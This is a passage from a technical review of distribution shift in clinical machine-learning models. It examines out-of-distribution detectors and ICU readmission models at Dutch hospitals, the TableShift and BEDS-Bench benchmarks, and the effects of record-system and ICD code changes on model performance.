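A patient whose systolic pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose diastolic pressure is 1.5 below has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 45, compared with 2 for the average training patient. Filling in the systolic value first raises the expected squared distance from 2 to 17.1, and adding the diastolic value raises it to 45. The gains are 15.1 and 27.9, and they swap if the diastolic value comes first, so each pressure receives the average, 21.5. The clinician would see equally large contributions from two unremarkable readings and would have to work out that the combination is unusual. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features spread the importance in this way.

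They propose two checks. In the first, researchers split the data on a single feature, such as heart rate, train the detector on one side and score the other. For a good detector, that feature should have most of the SHAP importance. In the second, clinicians inspect the ordinary test patients with the highest novelty scores, compare their most influential features with typical values, and judge whether the reasons for the high scores make medical sense.

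The paper reports only computation times for SHAP, so it gives no evidence on whether clinicians found the explanations convincing. Explaining one patient took about 1.8 seconds for the autoencoder and PPCA, 24 seconds for the flow and 68 seconds for the local outlier factor. All the detectors could score a patient in under 0.2 seconds.

### Detection results

The table gives the size of each OOD group and the detection results. The treatment counts are best read as patient-days, because one patient can contribute several.

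| OOD group | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patients some days before discharge | Varies by day | Detection AUROC rose with the number of days for every detector except DUE; the flow was nearly perfect from 4–5 days |
| On a ventilator | 15,374 | Most detectors gave higher scores than to eligible patients; the flow separated the groups best |
| On continuous haemofiltration, a form of dialysis | 1,610 | As for ventilators |
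| On norepinephrine or enoximone, drugs that support the circulation | 774 and 57 | Flow reached 0.97–0.98 |
| Died in intensive care | 10 | Most detectors found them more easily than transferred patients |
| Moved to another hospital | 701 | Harder to detect than deaths |
| Confirmed and suspected COVID-19 | 130 and 140 | Flow above 0.90 for both; autoencoder, variational autoencoder and PPCA above 0.70 |

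Zadorozhny and colleagues concluded that the flow and the variational autoencoder performed consistently well. However, the flow did poorly on the patients who died and had an autopsy. They suggest this is because that experiment used many more categorical features. Chance could also explain the result, because the group contained only four people. With so few, even a detection AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.13.

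The tests did expose DUE as a weak detector, because it did not give higher scores to patients further from discharge. A hospital could reasonably reject it for that reason.

### Why detection worked here

The Amsterdam detectors did far better than those in the 2020 test on withheld patient groups. The choice of groups probably explains most of the difference. Patients on ventilators or circulatory drugs are much sicker than patients about to leave intensive care, and many features reflect this.

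By the earlier distance calculation, with 56 independent features, the simple distance detector has an AUROC of 0.98 for a group that differs from the training patients by two standard deviations on ten features. It could barely detect a group with a small difference on every feature, though that group could be just as important clinically.

Many of the OOD rows probably belong to the same patients as the training rows. According to de Hond and colleagues, 68.6% of the 15,753 Amsterdam patients received circulatory drugs during their stay. The same patient could therefore count as OOD while on norepinephrine and as ID on the day of discharge. The detector has to recognise a day of severe illness, which is easier than recognising a new kind of patient.

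Some features also strongly suggest which treatment a patient is receiving. Zadorozhny and colleagues note that no feature directly records whether a patient is on a ventilator, so the detector has to infer it. But their list includes tidal volume (the size of each breath), which staff normally read from the ventilator, as well as the inspired oxygen fraction and the depth of sedation.

A hospital would not need a detector to find these patients, because its records show ventilation and drug orders, and a rule based on them could stop the model from giving a prediction. The tests are more useful as a minimum requirement. A detector that misses ventilated patients is unlikely to recognise a subtler difference, but one that finds them may still miss it. The flow, for example, ranked among the best detectors in Amsterdam but scored worst of 24 detectors on MIMIC-IV's other care units.

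The COVID-19 result is more interesting, because no hospital could have written a rule for the disease in advance, but it is still hard to interpret. The training patients were eligible for discharge planning, while many people with COVID-19 in intensive care needed a ventilator, so a detector of severe illness would also flag them. The flow scored above 0.90 on both suspected and confirmed cases, which suggests that it responded to something the two groups shared. Their records also came from a separate national collection, the Dutch Data Warehouse, so differences in data extraction may have contributed. Testing the detectors on patients with severe influenza or bacterial pneumonia, with records extracted in the same way, would have shown whether they detected anything specific to COVID-19.

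None of these tests measures whether the readmission model was wrong about the flagged patients. That question barely applies to a patient still on a ventilator, because the model predicts what happens after discharge. To find out whether high novelty scores go with bad predictions, researchers need patients who leave intensive care, at hospitals where they can compare predictions with outcomes.

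### The readmission model at other Dutch hospitals

Patients in Leiden and Amsterdam looked similar, with average ages of 62.2 and 63.4, an average body mass index of 26.4 at both, and about 70% at each receiving circulatory drugs. The original model still predicted readmission or death less well in Leiden, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.78 in Amsterdam. De Hond and colleagues then trained a new model on Leiden data, which reached 0.79 on Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019. They had also changed some features and added the patient's specialty, so the gain does not come from local data alone.

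Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, compared three hospitals that use Pacmed Critical. The data covered 15,328 patients from Amsterdam UMC and, from two large teaching hospitals, 19,417 from OLVG in Amsterdam and 10,092 from Maasstad in Rotterdam. The rates of readmission or death within seven days were 5.9%, 6.9% and 7.1%, respectively. They trained one model at each hospital and another on the combined data from OLVG and Maasstad. All the models used the same 52 features, which did not include counts of measurements.

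The table gives the AUROC for predicting readmission or death. Each row is a test hospital and each column is the source of the training data.

| Test hospital | Maasstad | OLVG | Maasstad and OLVG | Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.692 |
| OLVG | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.765 |

The imported models lost the most at Amsterdam UMC, where they scored 0.054 to 0.068 below the local model. Most of the difficulty comes from heart surgery, which Maasstad does not perform and which accounts for about half of the patients at Amsterdam UMC and OLVG.

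At Amsterdam UMC, 2.2% of heart surgery patients were readmitted or died, compared with 9.2% of other patients. The OLVG model predicted an average risk of 8.5% for the heart surgery patients and 11.3% for the others. Within each group, it ranked patients almost as well as the local model, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773 for heart surgery patients and 0.661 against 0.681 for the others. Across all patients, the gap was three times as large (0.705 against 0.765), because the model overestimated risk nearly fourfold for heart surgery patients and by about a fifth for the others. A single correction to the baseline risk would not close the gap, because the two groups need different corrections.

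OLVG had plenty of heart surgery patients in its training data, so a lack of them can't explain its model's error. Dam and colleagues note that OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive techniques and that each hospital has its own protocol for admitting and discharging these patients. They think the relation between a patient's condition and the risk may differ between hospitals, which would be concept shift. The most influential feature in the Amsterdam UMC model was whether staff had measured creatine kinase-MB, a marker of heart damage. Having this test done can be a good sign of a routine heart operation at one hospital and mean something else at another.

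### Whether high novelty scores go with bad predictions

Dam and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on each hospital's data and on the combined data, and used the reconstruction error as an OOD score. They first compared the scores that autoencoders from different hospitals gave the same patients. For the OLVG patients, the scores from the Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders had a correlation of 0.481, which rose to 0.874 when Dam and colleagues removed the heart surgery patients. The scores therefore reflected the main difference in patients between the two hospitals.

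The scores were much less useful for finding bad predictions. As the combined autoencoder's OOD score rose, the Amsterdam UMC model's performance declined, while the imported models stayed at a roughly constant, lower level. The local model's advantage was therefore greatest for patients with the lowest scores. Heart surgery may explain this too, since the models performed comparably at every score level once heart surgery patients were excluded. An Amsterdam patient recovering from heart surgery can resemble an OLVG patient in every feature and still have a much lower risk, a difference that no OOD score would detect.

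All the models did worse on the patients above the 99th percentile of the OOD score. One per cent of the Amsterdam UMC cohort is only about 150 patients, who would have about nine readmissions or deaths at the average rate.

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent relation between OOD status and model error. The researchers predicted death within 30 days of a procedure that replaces the aortic valve without open surgery. They used 10,693 patients from the five largest centres in a Dutch registry, of whom 3.3% died. For each hospital in turn, they trained a logistic regression on the other four and used an autoencoder to divide the held-out patients into an ID-like group and an OOD group. The error was markedly higher in the OOD group at all five hospitals.

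They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1). A hospital's overall score is conveniently the weighted average of its groups' scores, but the score also rises with the death rate, even if the predictions are as good as they can be. For a patient whose true risk is p, a model that predicts exactly p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.029 at a risk of 3% and 0.074 at 8%. If the unusual patients are also sicker, which is likely, the OOD group would have a higher error even with a perfect model. Comparing each group's score with that of a forecast equal to the group's own death rate would remove much of this effect.

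The same study includes a better test of whether a model performs poorly because the patients are unfamiliar or because the model is faulty. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reweighted the patients at each held-out hospital to match the training population. At three of the hospitals, the gap between the model's performance on patients from the training population and on the new patients shrank or disappeared, so it came mostly from differences in the patients. At a fourth, Hospital 5, the gap remained. Hospital 5 inserted the valve through the femoral artery in the groin in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere, so its practice may differ in ways that matching on patient features can't fully remove.

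### Whether training on the new hospital's data helps

Researchers have struggled to find a truly out-of-distribution (OOD) hospital in eICU. In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Critical Care*, Spathis and Hyland (2022) assumed that if a hospital is truly OOD, a model trained on some of its data should predict better there than a model trained without it. They left out one hospital at a time, and also split patients by their features, then compared models trained with different amounts of the withheld data. Training on the supposedly OOD data did not improve performance. They suggest that the way eICU harmonises and samples its data may be partly responsible.

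Their result agrees with the earlier finding that models transferred well between US regions. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, offer another explanation, which is that the database has more than 200 hospitals, so almost every hospital that researchers leave out has a similar one in the training data.

The small size of the hospitals also limits the test. An average eICU hospital has about 970 stays, so its data add little to a training set of 200,000. At a death rate of 5.5%, it has about 53 deaths, so a mortality AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two models on the same patients reduces the uncertainty, but an AUROC gain of 0.01 at a single hospital would still be hard to confirm.

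Rockenschaub and colleagues did find clear performance gaps when they compared whole databases. They combined eICU and MIMIC-IV with databases from Amsterdam and Bern, for a total of 311,400 stays, and prepared all four with the same software. When a model for acute kidney injury trained on the Amsterdam data was tested on eICU, its AUROC fell by 0.21. Models trained on several databases performed about as well as the best single-database model. As in the US regional experiment, five algorithms designed to improve transfer did not consistently beat ordinary training.

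They also show why a stable AUROC can hide a loss. A sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it seemed to transfer well, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a model on the new site's data, if the site has enough patients, and reporting both results. This comparison is similar to Spathis and Hyland's, but the results from the Dutch hospitals differ from those in eICU. At Amsterdam UMC, a model trained on local data outperformed the best imported one by 0.054.

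How much a hospital should rely on outside data depends on how much it has of its own. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, a study of multi-centre data. With very little local data, a hospital does best to use the external model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients, and with enough, the external data add nothing. OLVG and Maasstad seem to be in the third case, since the model trained on both hospitals' data scored the same at each hospital as that hospital's own model.

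## TableShift and its clinical tasks

The comparisons between Dutch hospitals measured how much a model's predictions worsen on new patients, whether or not a detector would notice the change. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) applied the same approach to tables from many fields. The benchmark has 15 tasks, each with a yes-or-no outcome and a held-out domain, a group of rows that the models never train on. Seven tasks concern health, and the others cover subjects such as income, voting, home loans and school software.

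Gardner and colleagues score each model by its accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. They measure it on unseen rows from the training domain (ID) and on rows from the held-out domain (OOD), and call the difference the shift gap:

Δ = accuracy(OOD) − accuracy(ID)

For a well-tuned tree-based model, the gap ranges from −1.3 percentage points for income to −34.5 points for the school software. On the health tasks, it is between −3.4 and −6.3 points.

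### The seven health tasks

| Task | Data | Training group | Held-out group | Outcome rate, training and held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-III | Patients without Medicare or Medicaid | Patients with either | 8.5%, 12.4% |
| Intensive-care stay over 3 days | MIMIC-III | Patients without Medicare | Patients with Medicare | 39.8%, 45.6% |
| Readmission of people with diabetes | 130 US facilities, 1999–2008 | All other admission sources | Admitted through the emergency room | 41.6%, 49.4% |
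| Sepsis within 6 hours | Intensive care at two hospitals | Up to 47 hours in the unit | More than 47 hours | 1.2%, 7.5% |
| Diabetes | US telephone survey | White non-Hispanic people | All other groups | 12.7%, 17.4% |
| High blood pressure, age 50 and over | Same survey | Underweight or normal weight | Overweight or obese | 40.2%, 58.4% |
| Raised blood lead in children | US health examination survey | Family income above 1.3 times the poverty line | Lower income | 2.9%, 8.0% |

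Clinicians would most readily recognise the shifts in the diabetes and lead tasks. Medical studies have long recruited too many white participants and too few poor ones, and doctors then apply the results to everyone. A questionnaire that screens children for lead would be most useful in poor neighbourhoods. Both tasks exaggerate the problem by removing the underrepresented group from training altogether. The lead task also lacks data on children aged 1 to 5, which are restricted, even though young children absorb lead most easily.

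The sepsis shift is plausible for a model trained on the first two days of intensive care and then used on longer stays. The rows are hourly records, so the same patient may appear in both groups, as probably happened in the Amsterdam tests.

The other four are hard to imagine in practice because the held-out group is most of the population. It makes up 57% of admissions in the readmission task, 68% of respondents in the blood-pressure task, and 63% and 55% of patients in the two MIMIC-III tasks. No hospital would train a mortality model without its Medicare patients. Medicare covers Americans from the age of 65, so the insurance split is largely an age split, and a gradual change in the age mix would be realistic. For the readmission task, Gardner and colleagues describe a hospital that starts to receive patients from a new source, but they give no clinical reason for splitting by insurance.

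The stated outcome of the readmission task is readmission within 30 days, but a rate above 40% is implausibly high for that. The label probably counts any later readmission.

Gardner and colleagues chose the splits partly by how much they hurt model performance. They included a dataset only if tuned models showed a statistically significant performance gap, and where several splits seemed plausible, they took the one with the largest gap. They chose the emergency room split after trying various admission sources. For sepsis, they first split the data by hospital, found no gap and switched to time in the unit. The sepsis task therefore omits the change that a buyer of a sepsis model would worry about most, a move to another hospital. Selecting harmful shifts makes sense for comparing remedies, but the resulting gaps don't show how often a shift will hurt a hospital's model.

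### Three findings and the outcome rate

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. They included the tree-based models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, several neural networks designed for tables, and methods meant to resist shift, such as the GroupDRO, IRM, VREx and CORAL algorithms that Zhang and colleagues had tried on US regions. Each method had 100 rounds of tuning, judged by accuracy in the training domain. They report three main findings:

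- Across all tasks and methods, OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy (correlation 0.81).
- No method consistently beats the three tree-based models. Methods that narrow the gap do so by lowering ID accuracy.
- The gap grows with the change in the outcome rate (correlation about 0.7). Together with ID accuracy, this change explains 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

The third finding follows partly from arithmetic. Let p be the outcome rate, c the share of all patients whom a model correctly labels "yes", and w the share it wrongly labels "yes". Then

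accuracy = 1 − p + c − w.

A rule that always answers "no" has c = w = 0 and an accuracy of 1 − p. If the outcome is rare, few patients have a predicted risk above 50%, so a real model also labels few of them "yes" and its accuracy is close to 1 − p. When the outcome rate then rises by five percentage points, accuracy falls by about five points. The table compares LightGBM with the rule that always answers "no", whose accuracy follows from the outcome rates.

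| Task | LightGBM, ID | LightGBM, OOD | Always "no", ID | Always "no", OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised blood lead | 0.971 | 0.920 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Sepsis | 0.988 | 0.928 | 0.988 | 0.925 |
| Diabetes | 0.876 | 0.833 | 0.873 | 0.826 |
| Death in hospital | 0.946 | 0.883 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Readmission | 0.658 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.506 |
| Stay over 3 days | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.602 | 0.544 |
| High blood pressure | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.598 | 0.416 |

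On the lead task, all 12 methods that Gardner and colleagues could run have the same accuracy as a rule that always predicts the more common outcome, both in-distribution and in the held-out group. The methods identified essentially no children with raised lead, so the task cannot rank them or show whether poverty changes how the questionnaire answers relate to lead levels. On sepsis, diabetes and death in hospital, LightGBM beats the rule by less than one percentage point in the held-out group. Accuracy is informative only for the three tasks whose outcome rates are closer to 50%.

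The first finding holds for the health tasks, but mostly because some outcomes are rarer than others. Across the seven tasks, LightGBM's ID and OOD accuracies have a correlation of 0.998, and even the accuracies of a rule that always answers "no" have a correlation of 0.98. Comparing methods within one task is a better test. On readmission, the correlation across the 19 methods is about 0.94, although much of it comes from a few methods that barely learned the task.

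The second finding also holds. A tree-based model has the best OOD accuracy or ties for it on every health task except readmission, where the neural network NODE reached 0.624 and CatBoost 0.618, which is within the margin of error. On the mortality task, DANN, which trains a network to hide the domain a patient comes from, has a gap of 3.9 points, compared with 6.3 for LightGBM. But this smaller gap doesn't make DANN useful, because its in-distribution and OOD accuracies, 0.915 and 0.876, are the same as those from predicting that everyone survives.

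The third finding does not hold within the health tasks. The correlation between the size of the change in outcome rate and the size of the gap is 0.73 both for all 15 tasks and for the eight outside health, but −0.27 for the seven health tasks. Seven tasks are too few to establish a negative relation, and six of them have similar changes, between 4 and 8 points. The seventh, high blood pressure, has the largest change (18 points) but one of the smaller gaps. The paper's list of shift sizes obscures this exception because the values for diabetes and high blood pressure appear to be swapped.

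### What kind of shift the gap measures

Even a perfect model can lose accuracy when the patient population changes. In the earlier example of an ageing population, with risks of 5% for younger and 20% for older patients, a model that knows both risks exactly predicts survival for everyone, since no risk exceeds 50%. As the share of older patients doubles, its accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%. This is covariate shift in the strict sense, and retraining could not improve the model, yet the gap is as large as those on the health tasks. To find out how much of a gap is avoidable, researchers need to compare the model with one trained on the held-out group, as Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend. Gardner and colleagues do not report this comparison.

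Gardner and colleagues, like Butler and colleagues, hold that real shifts are usually mixed. They also suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift rather than concept shift may explain most of the gap that remains after accounting for the outcome rate. The evidence for this is weak. Their measure of concept shift passes the ID and OOD rows through a trained network and compares the network's internal values for the two groups. It uses no outcomes from the held-out group, so it would be zero if p(y|x) changed and p(x) stayed the same. Its 0.99 correlation with their measure of covariate shift comes from the two intensive-care tasks, which score in the tens of billions on both measures, while no other task exceeds 14 million on either. Gardner and colleagues caution that the measures are only approximate.

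Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, argue that researchers should specify which kind of shift a benchmark contains, because a method that works for one kind can fail for another. In the tabular datasets they examined, the most common kind was a change in p(y|x), the relation between features and outcome. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that these shifts are harder to handle because the training data may contain little information about the new relation. It adds that they often arise when variables left out of the table are distributed differently in the two populations.

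The lead task could easily contain such a shift. Older housing is a known risk, so suppose that 10% of children in old homes and 1% of children in newer homes have raised lead, and that the questionnaire does not ask about the home. If 20% of better-off families live in old homes, a child from such a family has a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. If 80% of poor families live in old homes, a poor child with identical answers has a risk of 8.2%. The figures in this example are invented, but the resulting risks are close to the real rates of 2.9% and 8.0%. Adding a question about the home would correct the prediction for the poor child, but reweighting the better-off families' records would not, because the answers are the same in both groups.

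A hospital in this position has to start recording the missing variable or refit the model on local outcomes. It cannot tell from the size of an accuracy gap whether it needs to do either, or whether a simpler correction to the baseline risk would be enough.

### Predicting the loss from the distance between datasets

A hospital could estimate how much accuracy a model would lose in a shift if that loss tracked some measure of distance between the two populations. Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TABMF*, tested this on nine TableShift tasks, three of them from health (high blood pressure, readmission and diabetes). They adapted tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks described earlier, to turn a whole dataset into one vector. For each task, they measured the distance between the vectors of the ID and OOD test sets and compared it with the average accuracy loss that Gardner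 and colleagues had published. Tasks with larger distances generally had larger losses, with Spearman correlations of 0.933 and 0.917 for the two versions of their method.

The vectors describe the outcomes as well as the inputs, so the distance may mainly reflect the change in outcome rate. The difference between the published outcome rates alone has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the nine losses, as high as the better of the two methods. Swapping two nearly tied tasks would lower this correlation to 0.88. A hospital would also need to know its new patients' outcomes to use the method, and could then measure the accuracy directly.

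### Tabular foundation models on three of the tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine tabular foundation models predict under distribution shift: four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. They used three TableShift datasets, on home loans, voting and childhood lead, and only the last concerns health. The models ran with default settings and no further training. TabFM and LimiX have no voting results because that dataset was too large for them. The study did not test whether a monitor could warn of a drop in performance, which is the problem Nguyen and colleagues address.

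Loza and colleagues found gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 between ID and OOD AUROC for predicting the outcome. The gaps were largest on childhood lead and smallest on voting. They conclude that every model got worse under shift, although they mention a few slightly negative gaps, where a model scored better on the held-out group. Models pretrained on real tables had the highest OOD scores, but their gaps were no smaller than those of the other models. LimiX scored below most of the others on the held-out groups for home loans and lead, although *LimiX* (2025) had reported gains in out-of-distribution prediction.

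The size of the performance drop depends heavily on the measure used. In the home-loan data, the outcome rate rises from 25.5% to 56.9%, and most of the methods that Gardner and colleagues tested lost 31 points of accuracy because they always gave the same answer. The foundation models lost at most 0.06 in AUROC on the same split. Although these are different models, the contrast suggests that the ranking of borrowers largely carried over and that the yes-or-no threshold caused most of the accuracy loss.

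The lead result is more interesting in AUROC than it was in TableShift. A condition being more common does not by itself lower AUROC, so the drop suggests that the models ranked poor children less accurately. The evidence is thin, though, and the gap of 0.06 could be partly chance. The ID test set has 1,476 children, of whom about 43 have raised lead, so an AUROC of about 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Testing nine models and repeating the runs with five random seeds does not remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same test children.

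Loza and colleagues also found that models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, in line with the first TableShift finding. *Beyond IID* (2026) shows that hospitals cannot always rely on this pattern. It compares 11 models on 142 datasets, splitting each dataset at random, by time, or by group, depending on its intended use. In a group split, all test rows come from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, tabular foundation models led or were competitive on random splits and remained competitive on splits by time. On new groups, they performed worse than tree-based models and conventional neural networks. The model that performs best on a random split of one hospital's records may therefore not be the best choice for another hospital.

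### BEDS-Bench, a benchmark of health records alone

*BEDS-Bench*, the source of the earlier results on newborns and on men and women, also tests how well predictions carry over to new patients. Unlike TableShift, it scores both how well a model ranks patients by risk and how accurate the predicted risks are, and it includes shifts that don't reduce performance. Training sets within each comparison are the same size, which avoids the problem of unequal sizes that made the 2020 result on emergency admissions hard to interpret.

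Its most realistic test imitates an ageing population. The researchers trained seven algorithms on MIMIC-III patients aged 15 to 50 and tested them on successively older groups. The table gives the range of results across the seven algorithms for predicting death in hospital. To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sort patients into bins by predicted risk, add up the absolute differences between predicted and actual deaths in each bin, and divide by the number of patients.

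| Age of test patients | Mortality AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 15–50 (as in training) | 0.717–0.784 | 0.115–0.148 |
| 50–60 | 0.732–0.793 | 0.137–0.185 |
| 60–70 | 0.668–0.744 | 0.156–0.201 |
| 70–80 | 0.631–0.706 | 0.176–0.227 |
| Over 80 | 0.591–0.667 | 0.225–0.315 |

The calibration error is at least 0.115 for all seven algorithms on patients like those in training, and it rises with each older group. Predicting the average death rate for everyone would give an error of zero, so the algorithms estimated risk badly even without a shift. The mortality AUROC stays about the same up to age 60, and four of the seven algorithms rank patients aged 50 to 60 slightly better than patients of the training ages. A modest rise in average age might therefore do little harm to the ranking. Above age 60, the AUROC falls with each older group for every algorithm.

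The benchmark's other large test uses data from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, covering 13,450 stays between 2010 and 2018. The Boston and Zhejiang databases used different codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests, so the researchers kept only what they could translate into a common vocabulary. Algorithms trained on the Boston adults predicted mortality among the Chinese children with AUROCs of 0.307 to 0.685, compared with 0.747 to 0.834 for the same algorithms trained on the children. The loss is large, and training on local data avoids it, but age, country, hospital and record system all changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. It also doesn't reflect a realistic use, since no clinician would use an adult mortality model on children.

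The same comparison shows no loss when a model trained on men is applied to women. Tested on women, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.779 when trained on other women and 0.781 when trained on men. The published mortality results for the age test do not allow this comparison because they include no model trained on the oldest patients. Death may be harder to predict after 80, when many patients are seriously ill, so the fall in AUROC may not be entirely a failure to transfer.

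## When a hospital changes its records, codes or tests

TableShift and BEDS-Bench change which patients a model receives. A hospital can also change how it records the same patients by installing new software, adopting new diagnosis codes or buying a different laboratory kit. Researchers have documented several of these changes in enough detail to compare them with the simulated shifts.

### The 2008 change of record system in Boston

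Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind MIMIC, replaced its bedside record system, CareVue, with MetaVision in 2008. MetaVision gave the measurements new item numbers. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. If a model trained on the CareVue records has one column per item number, its old heart-rate column stays empty after the switch, and the new readings arrive in a column it has never learned to use.

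The public version of MIMIC-III scrambles the dates, so researchers usually split its patients at random and train models on records from both systems. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years of care under a special agreement. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients. The models used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 patients' first intensive-care stays to predict death in the unit, which occurred in 7.4% of patients.

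They compared two main ways of arranging the 181 laboratory and bedside items. The raw version has one set of columns per item number. For the grouped version, they used expert knowledge to merge the items into 68 clinical concepts, converting units and averaging the values. For example, one glucose concept combines finger-stick, serum and whole-blood readings. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death, averaged over the test years, and the largest fall from the 2003 value in any later year.

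| Model | Average, raw items | Average, grouped | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A fall of 0.29 would take a model from 0.85 to 0.56, close to guessing. With raw items, performance dropped sharply in 2008 and most models did not recover quickly, even though each year's training set included all the new system's records to date. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. On a second task, predicting stays of more than three days, grouping also cut the random forest's largest fall from 0.10 to 0.03.

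Chance probably accounts for part of the 0.06 drop in AUROC that remains after grouping. The cohort has about 2,000 patients a year, of whom roughly 146 died, so each yearly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. Even if nothing had changed, the lowest AUROC in the nine years after 2003 would be about 0.03 below the 2003 value on average.

Automatic alternatives to expert grouping did worse. Compressing the raw items with principal component analysis gave lower scores than using them unchanged. Matching the items' text descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped GRU-D and logistic regression to some extent, but not the other two models. A random split of the data hides most of the drop in performance over time. On raw items, the random forest scored 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues ignored the dates, but 0.76 when it was tested on future years. With grouped items, the scores were 0.86 and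 0.85.

*Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper by the same group, tested a random forest without retraining it. Trained on grouped data from 1,982 patients in 2001 and 2002, the model predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.744. It therefore kept much of its ability to rank patients by risk after ten years of changes in care.

Removing features is the simulated shift closest to the 2008 change. But the tests by Cheng and colleagues delete the information, whereas in Boston the heart rates were still recorded under another item number, and a table matching old and new numbers recovered most of the loss. The Boston switch also emptied nearly all the old columns on the same day. If software fills empty columns with the training average, a simple distance detector that receives only the filled values would rate every patient after the switch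 as typical. Counting the empty columns would reveal the change immediately. Benchmarks that start from clinical variables such as heart rate, including the 2020 test, have already merged the item numbers, so they cannot show how a model would perform after this kind of change.

A hospital that knows about a software change in advance can prepare its models for it. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University Hospital of Bern, whose models warn of organ failure in intensive care, moved to a new data system in 2024. The developers revised the mapping of variables, tested the models on patients from the new system, and briefly ran them silently before staff saw any alarms.

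### The switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. The new list is about five times as long. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) reports that 27% of the diagnosis codes had a convoluted mapping from one version to the other and 3% had none.

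Lee and colleagues studied the switch in MarketScan, a database of US insurance claims, using patients with coronary artery disease. They predicted whether a patient would develop heart failure or a stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead, and matched each patient who did to a control of the same age and sex with the same number of visits. They converted all the old codes to new ones with the official US conversion table. They also kept only the first three characters of each code, which is roughly equivalent to the grouping that worked in Boston. This reduced the number of distinct codes from 6,629 to 1,474 in the 360-day heart failure task.

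Even after this conversion, some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, appeared about twice as often or more after the switch. A neural network trained on patients up to the end of 2013 lost performance gradually over the following months and then quickly from October to December 2015. The change in codes probably caused the rapid drop, since the patients are unlikely to have changed so much in three months. The codes also identify who has heart failure or a stroke, so the switch may have changed the recorded outcomes as well as the inputs.

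Lee and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance by reweighting the earlier patients. They chose weights so that the frequencies of the codes, and a network's internal summary of each patient's history, matched those of patients from the first three months after the switch. They trained the networks on the reweighted patients and tested them on patients from January 2016 onwards. Across six networks, both diseases and all three horizons, reweighting raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.002 to 0.020. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure when half the patients are cases, and the networks scored between 0.56 and 0.71 before reweighting.

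Reweighting old records may not help much when a code changes meaning. Suppose a code used to cover only condition A, which affects 5% of patients and carries a 30% risk of heart failure. After the switch, it also covers condition B, which affects another 5% and carries a 10% risk. The code now appears twice as often, and patients with it have an average risk of 20%. Reweighting can double the influence of the old patients with the code to match its new frequency, but they all have condition A, so the model's estimate of p(y|x) for the code is still 30% instead of 20%.

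Keeping the old data had a larger effect. A network trained only on the three months of records after the switch predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.58, while one trained on reweighted patients from before the switch reached 0.66. Lee and colleagues did not include the earlier patients without reweighting in that comparison, so most of the gain could come from the much larger number of patients.

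The closest simulated shift to the ICD switch comes from Ovadia and colleagues, who randomly replaced categories in advertising data. Random replacement weakens every category's link with the outcome, whereas the ICD switch changed some categories a great deal and others hardly at all, and did so in the same way for every patient. A hospital could test the effect of the switch directly by converting old records with the official conversion table and comparing the predictions before and after.

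New codes can also change what existing codes mean. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code until April 2020, so staff recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. For those months, the pneumonia code included a disease that was absent from all earlier training data.

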